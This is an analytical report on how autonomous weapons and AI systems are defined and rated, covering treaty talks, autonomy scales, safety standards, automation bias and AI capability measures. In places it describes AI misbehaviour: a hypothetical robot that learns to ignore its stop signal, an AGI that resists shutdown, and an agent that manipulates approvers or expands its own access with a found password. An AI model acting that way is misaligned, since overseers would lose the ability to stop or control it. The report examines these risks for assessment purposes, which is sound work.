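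The other example is a hypothetical armed ground robot. An officer tells it in ordinary language to keep a supply road open. It makes its own plan, picks its own targets and keeps learning in the field. After a month, it uses tactics its designers did not foresee. It has also learned to ignore the stop signal, because stopping interferes with its task. It still tries to avoid shooting civilians.

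| Definition or policy | Radar-hunting munition | Self-learning robot |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| ICRC, 2021 | Autonomous; acceptable against military radars, within limits | Autonomous; unacceptable if people cannot predict its effects |
| UK doctrine, 2017 | Automated, because it follows preset rules | Autonomous, if its planning counts as understanding |
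| UK policy, 2022 | No fixed category; depends on the human involvement in its use | Opposed, because people have lost meaningful involvement |
| China, 2022, if a weapon needs all five marks | Not "unacceptable": it doesn't evolve or attack indiscriminately | Not "unacceptable": it tries to spare civilians |
| Geneva text, 2026 | Covered, because it chooses within a class of targets | Covered, for the same reason |

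The US, ICRC and Geneva definitions give both weapons the same label, although only the robot has escaped its owners' control. Analysts who recorded only the label would miss the escape, which is the most alarming fact about the robot.

China's marks describe the robot's danger better than any other definition in the table, yet the robot falls outside the "unacceptable" class because it aims carefully. It isn't "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it, and the same is true of the munition. China's papers call the list non-exhaustive and do not make clear whether a weapon must have every mark to be unacceptable. If one mark were enough, the robot would be unacceptable, but so would an artillery shell, which nobody can stop in flight. For threat assessment, the marks are more useful as a checklist with a separate entry for each.

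### What each side gains from a wide or narrow definition

A wide definition appeals to supporters of a treaty because it would subject weapons that armies already use to international rules. But it also gives governments that rely on automatic guns to protect their ships a reason to resist. Switzerland and others try to reduce that resistance by proposing to prohibit some systems and regulate the rest, which the Swiss delegation called a "two-tier approach" in a United Nations transcript. Under such a treaty, a navy could keep its Phalanx guns if it accepted limits on their use.

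A government that defines fully autonomous weapons narrowly can condemn them while giving up little. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. If a weapon had to have all five characteristics in China's definition, the ban would probably not have affected any weapon in service. Critics raised the same objection to the 2017 British definition, and they had better evidence because the British doctrine itself stated that no such weapon existed.

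A category can be useful even when no existing weapon fits it. In 1995 the members of the CCW banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely, and a state might reasonably want to ban self-modifying weapons before anyone builds one. But a category that requires all five of China's criteria would probably stay empty. A military might well build a weapon that learns in the field, but it has little reason to build one that also kills indiscriminately and cannot be stopped.

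Small changes in wording can also affect which weapons a definition covers. An earlier draft of the Geneva text covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target, and the December 2025 version added "identify". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes this as one of the most debated issues at the September 2025 session. Each added verb is another task the machine must be able to do alone to meet the definition. If a separate intelligence system identifies the targets and a drone only selects among them and attacks, a government could argue that the drone falls outside the definition. The reference to a "combination" of components weakens that argument, because the two systems together may still do all three tasks.

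### The November 2026 review conference

By September 2026, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, up from 42 a year earlier. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the adopted text did not reflect all the progress made in the talks but was good enough to start negotiations from. The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference, which had the power to open treaty negotiations.

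Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They argued that the existing laws of war were written without automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

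Russia had said at the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that such weapons could even reduce harm in war. It accepted that people should control them but wanted each state to decide how. On the opening day of the November conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, and delegates had to continue informally.

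The United States preferred voluntary guidelines. It proposed five more years of talks on them, according to an NPR report cited in Stanciuc's *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026). The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

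Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how negotiators weakened the text on the last night. The proposal for a protocol first became one for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty accepted the changes because they feared leaving with nothing.

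The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement "a significant step forward". The group will at least be drafting an instrument, whereas its previous mandate covered only the possible elements of one.

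The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots said that delay puts civilians at risk while armies are already using AI in targeting. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the result an "empty agreement".

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW, a course Russia had already called counterproductive. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is a precedent. Its supporters negotiated it elsewhere after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. They did not need the consent of the United States, Russia or China, and none of the three has joined.

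## Numbered scales of autonomy and their limits

Diplomats work with a few broad categories because a treaty either covers a weapon or doesn't. Engineers need finer distinctions to divide work between people and machines, so they have rated automation on numbered scales since the 1970s. Military planners, safety officials and builders of AI agents later made their own scales. The numbers are not comparable across scales. A 1 means no automation on the oldest scale but complete control by software in the main US safety standard.

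### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a ten-level scale for people operating undersea vehicles remotely. It describes how a person and a computer share a single decision. Later writers changed the wording slightly, and the usual version is as follows.

| Level | The computer's part |
|---|---|
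| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
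| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Software that gives an officer a shortlist of targets is at level 3. If it picks one target and attacks once the officer agrees, it is at level 5, which puts a human in the loop. Level 6 is close to having a human on the loop. A ship's automatic gun that a sailor can switch off is nominally at level 6, but it operates at level 7 if it fires before the sailor has time to react.

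The steps on the scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, and levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports, so a drone at level 9 decides no more than one at level 7 but reports less to its owners. Reduced reporting would worry anyone concerned about loss of control, but a higher autonomy score is a poor way to record it.

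In 2000 Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed a different weakness of the scale, that most jobs involve more than one decision. They divided a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it, and rated the automation of each function separately.

A missile battery might use radar to find aircraft and software to label them friendly or hostile. The crew decides whether to fire, and the launcher carries out the launch automatically. Automation is then high for gathering information, analysing it and acting on the decision, but low for the decision itself. An inspector who looked only at the decision would call the battery manual, even though the crew may be unable to check the label they rely on.

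### ALFUS and its three axes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began holding workshops on robot autonomy with the armed forces, other agencies and contractors in 2003. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) set out the results in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*. They point out that a washing machine needs no human help during a cycle, yet nobody considers it highly autonomous. Their framework therefore rates an uncrewed system on three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people.

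Human independence is the axis closest to what "autonomy" means elsewhere. Its measures include the share of mission time that operators spend interacting with the machine and the share of the plan that people wrote in advance. A reference table runs from 0, for remote control, to 10, where human interaction approaches zero. At level 4 a person approves decisions and interacts with the machine 36% to 65% of the time, while at level 7 a person sets strategic goals and interacts with it 6% to 35% of the time.

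To measure how difficult an environment is, Huang and colleagues propose dividing the number of choices open to a robot by the number that would serve its mission. In an open field where every direction is acceptable, the ratio is 1. If only two of eight directions would serve the mission, it is 4, and in a dead end it is infinite. A railway line and a tunnel through rubble both score 1, even though the tunnel is harder to get through, so the framework adds a separate grade for how hard the correct choice is to carry out.

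Combining the axes into one figure can hide differences between systems. In an example from the framework, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence add up to 15, but so do 2, 5 and 8, and 7, 2 and 6. The second set could describe a simple munition that searches for targets on its own, and the third a machine that handles complicated missions in easy surroundings. Huang and colleagues consider a single index over-simplified. They also warn that an average can hide a fatal weakness. In their view, the lower score should count, because a robot with excellent tactics but poor perception cannot carry out those tactics.

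The way the framework's software tool averages scores can also be misleading. In one illustration, a subtask has scores of 6 and 8, with weights of 1 and 1.2, and the tool calculates (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8. Because it divides by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights, two scores of 10 with the same weights would average 11 on a scale that stops at 10.

Huang and colleagues also ask whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot that needs no operator. It does on the independence axis. This is the right answer for threat assessment, provided the analyst also records the other two axes.

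Rating a foreign weapon on these axes is much harder than rating one's own, because an observer can watch a drone fly but can't see how much of its route a person planned. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) notes that existing measures work only during design or testing, and that none relies on observed behaviour. It outlines a measure that does, partly because defences against autonomous systems depend on recognising them. Until such a measure is shown to work, a published autonomy level for an adversary's drone is mostly a guess about its software.

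### Software control in MIL-STD-882E

Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by its severity and its probability. For software, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware, because past data cannot show how likely a particular software function is to fail. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories, then combine the category with the severity of the worst possible accident to get a "software criticality index".

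| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no possibility of planned, safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
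| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

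In *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) explain that a low category number means more software control. The index determines how much checking engineers must do. At index 1, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. Index 4 requires safety testing but no analysis, and index 5 requires neither. A programme that skips the required work must record a high risk at index 1 and a medium risk at index 3, although the index itself is not a risk score.

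The table's cells come from the 2012 text. The latest edition is Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), dated 27 September 2023. It was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued safety rules for one of its test centres. Those rules cite Change 1 and keep the five categories, but relabel them A to E.

Two examples show how the matrix works when the worst accident is catastrophic, which includes any accident that could kill someone.

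Software that fires a ship's gun is in category 1 if nobody can detect an error and intervene before the shot, and the catastrophic column gives it index 1. If independent safeguards have time to stop the shot, the function moves to category 2, but the index is still 1, so engineers have to examine the code either way. The function reaches category 3 and index 2 only if someone else must complete the firing command and the system has redundant safeguards.

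The safety standard's labels conflict with those in Directive 3000.09. A supervised automatic gun is autonomous under the directive, but its firing software can be "semi-autonomous" under the standard because safeguards have time to act. A homing missile that a pilot aims at a specific ship is semi-autonomous under the directive, but its guidance software may be "autonomous" under the standard if nobody can stop it after launch. A briefing that calls a weapon semi-autonomous should therefore name the document whose definition it uses.

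The second example is software that only advises, such as a program that ranks targets for an officer. It could belong in any of three categories:

- In category 4 the software informs a decision, but nobody has to act to prevent an accident. The index is 3, so nobody has to analyse the design or the code.
- In category 3 the information is critical to the decision, and several independent safeguards would catch an error. The index is 2.
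- In category 2 the display calls for an immediate, rehearsed response, and a fault would allow an accident to happen. An alert that an incoming missile will hit in seconds is an example. The index is 1, the same as for the gun.

Read literally, the definitions put most target-ranking software in category 4, because no attack takes place if the officer ignores the list. Category 4 is the least demanding of the three, so a programme office short of time has an obvious reason to choose it. The choice is safe only if the officer would notice a bad recommendation.

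### How advice becomes a decision

The Air Force test centre's rules limit how much engineers can rely on a human check. They put the probability of human error in safety-critical work between 0.001 and 0.1, so a person's vigilance cannot bring the rated probability of an accident below "occasional". Even these rules may overestimate a person's reliability when that person is checking a computer, because people tend to accept an automated aid's output and stop looking for evidence against it, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

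In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges that were always right. Some also had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention and what to do about it. The aid was very reliable but occasionally failed. When it missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation in about 65% of cases.

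Experience doesn't remove automation bias. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed a healthy engine. All the pilots who received the message shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. Adding a second person may not help much either, since Skitka's group found in 2000 that two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow bad advice, but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

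Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. Officers would approve at most five of the 50 if they missed errors at the rates in the Air Force rules, but about 32 if they missed them as often as the students did. Targeting officers are not students in a simulator, so 32 is not a forecast. But the calculation shows that the number of wrong targets approved depends heavily on whether the officers' errors are independent of the program's.

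On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The American crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A human decided to engage, and the system was no higher than level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the crew had little information besides the computer's label.

Automation bias varies with how much people know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. An army could therefore reduce the danger by choosing and training its officers well, though this would not give them more time or a second source of information.

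### The case against a single number

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US secretary of defense, wanted the Pentagon to stop using levels of autonomy altogether. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reviews many studies that the department had paid for and concludes that levels are not much help in designing systems and can do harm. Sheridan had meant his scale as a vocabulary for describing what a person and a machine are doing at a given moment, but planners had come to treat it as a measure of progress, with each service aiming for the next level.

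The board's main technical objection is that a machine does several things at once. A drone may hold its altitude without help while a pilot chooses its route and an analyst searches its video. No single level describes the whole drone, because its level differs for each function and changes between take-off, search and attack.

Levels also direct attention to the vehicle instead of the people around it. The board found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol of uncrewed aircraft. An analyst who knew only that the aircraft could navigate by themselves would badly underestimate the staff needed to keep them flying.

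The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels with three questions about a system: which functions the pilot, team leader and commander each hand to a computer, how that division changes during a mission, and what trade-offs the design makes. For example, software tuned to perform best in expected conditions may break down in unexpected ones. The answers describe a system more fully than a number does, but two reviewers could answer very differently for the same system.

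The board's argument is weaker where it tells commanders that no system is fully autonomous because people supervise every machine to some degree and designers fix the limits of its independence. The board said this partly to calm fears of runaway machines. But a munition that nobody can recall has no supervisor in any useful sense once it is in the air, and designers' limits are less reassuring for an agent that can extend its own access.

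In *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues draw on the board's findings and add their own objections. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy: self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed, because NASA did not fully trust them and had a large team of engineers manage them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call the opposite combination, great freedom with little competence, over-trust.

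Self-sufficiency roughly corresponds to capability, and self-directedness to autonomy as threat assessors use the word. A single scale combines the two, so Bradshaw and colleagues argue that it can't always rank machines consistently. They also argue that competence depends on the setting. A household thermostat works alone for years in a living room but would fail outdoors in an Antarctic winter, and a level assigned to the thermostat would not show this difference.

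Several of their other objections concern design, such as the complaints that levels offer engineers little guidance and neglect teamwork between people and machines. These matter less to an intelligence analyst than the objections about order and context, because an analyst who ranks foreign weapons by autonomy level needs the ranking to be meaningful and to hold where the weapons will be used.

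### Why regulators keep using levels

Officials still have to decide which systems need a review, a licence or a trained operator, and they need a criterion that different officials would apply in the same way. A long description of how people and machines work together does not give them one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites the levels of driving automation as proof that numbered scales can support regulation and industry practice. Those levels run from 0 to 5 and separate cars whose drivers must watch the road from cars that can drive themselves under stated conditions.

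The comparison with self-driving cars is fair up to a point. Driving is one task on public roads, and a regulator can list the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A military drone may scout and attack on the same day, while an enemy jams its signals. For weapons, a threshold works better if it applies to one function at a time. MIL-STD-882E categorises each software function, and Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by who selects the target, so neither needs an overall level for the machine.

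Researchers still propose new scales. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for AI that helps write software and matches each to a range on the scale that Sheridan and Verplank created for undersea vehicles nearly half a century earlier.

### Levels for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without involving its user, who may be a person or another agent. To show that developers choose the level of autonomy, the paper uses an example with the same model, tools, computer and request at every level. The request is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

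| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports while the user does the research | Directs all the work; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice and preferences | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
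| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects what the agent proposes |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the activity log and can use an emergency off switch |

The level names can confuse readers who know an earlier scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists Feng and colleagues' levels alongside a 2023 set in which the AI system is the consultant at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant at level 3, and the agent is in charge.

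Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. One that can browse the web, run code and edit files has more agency, but little autonomy if it stops to ask its user before each step. A threat assessment should list an agent's tools under access, separately from its autonomy.

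Automation bias matters most at level 4. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent whose aims conflict with its user's could exploit this by gradually persuading the user to accept riskier actions. They also observe that if one simple approval lets a level 4 agent do something dangerous, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent. A military unit that moved an agent from level 5 to level 4 by adding an "approve" button might therefore reduce the risk very little.

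Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it a task with no help, then adding more human involvement in each round until it reaches a set score. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5. But an agent can fail alone either because it lacks the skill or because its developers built it to wait for permission, so the test could put an unskilled agent and a capable but restricted one at the same level. An operator could remove the restriction in a minute by changing a setting, so an assessor would need a separate test of capability to tell the two agents apart.

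They also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed. This suits an agent whose tools change only when its developer changes them. But if an agent finds a password and gains access to a new network, its certificate is out of date, and the developer may not know to renew it.

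## Scales of capability, from narrow to general AI

Assessors rate capability separately from autonomy because a system's level of autonomy does not show how skilled it is. They most often rate capability by breadth. Narrow AI performs one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess or finding tanks in photographs. General AI performs a wide range of mental tasks, including ones it was not designed for. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that would far outperform people at almost all mental tasks.

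Breadth and skill can vary independently. A chess engine plays better than any person but cannot read a map, while a newly hired clerk can learn hundreds of jobs but may be mediocre at all of them.

### How strategists have used the distinction

Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne applied the distinction to military strategy in *Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They called narrow systems "modular" and described them as optimised for a particular environment. They expected AI to disrupt existing balances of power in the very near future, but saw general AI as a more distant prospect. AI therefore does not have to be general to be dangerous. A navy with a much better program for finding submarines could threaten an enemy's nuclear deterrent, even if the program can do nothing else.

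The modular description fits current systems less well. In 2016 a planner could list a rival's modules and infer what its AI could do. A single language model can now translate an intercepted message, look for flaws in a program and draft a supply plan, so a planner can infer much less from a list of a rival's models.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, has sorted AI by method instead. In 2017 John Launchbury, who ran one of its offices, described three waves. In the first, programs reasoned from rules that experts had written, as tax software does. These programs could not learn and coped badly with uncertainty. The second wave was statistical learning, in which engineers train models on large datasets. Launchbury considered these models impressive on average but unreliable in individual cases. In the third wave, contextual adaptation,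 a system would build its own explanation of a situation and adjust when the situation changed. Such a system might recognise a truck under a tarpaulin by using a model of what trucks look like and how people hide them.

Launchbury's waves are a poor guide to capability because they describe how people build a system. Developers still train frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time, with statistical learning, the second-wave method. But these models can follow unfamiliar instructions and offer explanations for their answers, which resembles what Launchbury expected of the third wave. An analyst who classified them as second-wave and assumed they could not adapt would underestimate them.

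Mitre's Senate testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), sets out the dangers that he and Joel Predd had identified in a paper for the research organisation RAND. General AI might give its first owner a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables the enemy's means of striking back. It might shift power towards the states that adopt it best, or teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons. It might become an independent actor that resists attempts to turn it off. The race to build it might also cause a war through misjudgment, even if nobody succeeds in building it.

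Only the independent actor matches the claim that an AI could seize weapons for itself. In the other four cases, the danger comes mainly from how people use the technology or what they do to get it first. Some of the dangers don't require general AI. A narrow program that was exceptionally good at finding flaws in networks could produce the decisive cyberattack, and a race can start if people merely believe that general AI is near.

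Disagreement about what counts as general AI can affect decisions in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants learned that China planned to spend $200 billion on building general AI within 12 months, and then that a US company claimed to have achieved it. Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined the technology. Those who thought it would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

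### Google DeepMind's levels

A finer scale makes people specify what they think a system can do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated breadth and skill separately. They call a system narrow if it handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The skill level depends on how the system compares with adults who have the relevant skill. A translation program, for example, is compared with people who know both languages, not with the whole population.

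| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | No comparison | Calculator | Online service that passes tasks to human workers |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Target-recognition model facing new camouflage | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistant | Late-2026 frontier model (provisional) |
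| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Target-recognition model on clear photographs | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | Stockfish | None; this would be superintelligence |

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which reproduces part of the grid, lists Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, as Virtuoso Narrow. Stockfish, a modern chess engine, beats every human player and so reaches level 5. It still poses no military threat, because a high level in the narrow column reflects skill at one task, whatever that task is.

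A target-recognition model's capability level can vary with the images and conditions it is tested on. A model that labels clear daylight photographs better than 90% of trained image analysts would be Expert on those photographs, but smoke or an unfamiliar camouflage net might reduce its performance to that of an untrained recruit. A rating is useful only if it specifies the test images and conditions.

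Late-2026 frontier models, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, belong in the general column because they can take on unfamiliar tasks in many subjects. Their level is harder to settle. A Competent general system must at least match the median skilled adult on most mental tasks. Frontier models can finish some software tasks that take an expert about a working week. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested both models and four others on real work from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

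That standard may be higher than the median, so the result doesn't rule out a Competent rating. A cautious assessor could still argue for Emerging, because nobody has compared these models with skilled adults on most kinds of mental work.

Morris and colleagues classify autonomy separately from capability, from a tool that a person fully controls, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that acts on its own. Greater capability makes the more autonomous roles possible, but developers can still choose a less autonomous one. A Competent General model that only answers questions is a consultant. If a military unit gave it a login and a standing order, its autonomy would increase but its capability rating would stay the same.

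### Thresholds in company safety policies

AI companies decide what protections a model needs without an agreed definition of general AI. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in particular dangerous fields. If a model crosses one, or if tests cannot show that it hasn't, the company is supposed to add protections.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks AI capabilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and already during development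 for a Critical one.

Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels" for its thresholds. Its 2025 framework calls for early-warning tests so that the company can respond before a model reaches one. The response includes tighter security against model theft and a pre-release review of the case that the model is safe. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so it strengthened its security and added filters against requests for such help.

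The cybersecurity thresholds are the most relevant to the claim about seizing weapons. A model that crossed OpenAI's Critical level might be able to break into a missile battery's network, but the threshold does not cover whether the battery is connected to the outside world or whether an intruder could fire its weapons once inside. The companies also judge their own models and can rewrite the thresholds.

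### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is how long human experts typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It does not measure how long an agent can run by itself, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

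As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h / t)

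The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and b is 0.6, the formula gives an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes. The 99% figure is an extrapolation, because METR does not publish 99% horizons, which would take many more tasks to measure accurately. Still, a commander who needs software to work almost every time should expect a far shorter horizon than the 50% figure.

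An intruder who can keep trying may need much less reliability, but a given model will fail at some tasks however often it tries. In METR's data, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt at a mixed task has an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at every task would complete about 66% of them all, compared with 97% if those odds applied to every task.

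AI models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person, have grown quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

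The figures for individual models are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tests contained few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. It published an update with much longer tasks in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes that update, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

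METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any single model. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

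The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can raise its difficulty for AI by different amounts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

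A larger problem is that METR's original tasks come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR's November tests included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates Opus 5.5 and its peers "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

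*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for real tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Military assessors can take only limited reassurance from this gap. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's original tasks than to choosing a research direction, because the intruder can tell at once whether a password works. Staying hidden in a defended network for weeks requires more judgment, because the intruder may not learn of a mistake until the defenders react.

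### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The news agency AP (2026) reported this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the limit to well-specified tasks. A reader could therefore take the claim to cover work that METR had not measured.

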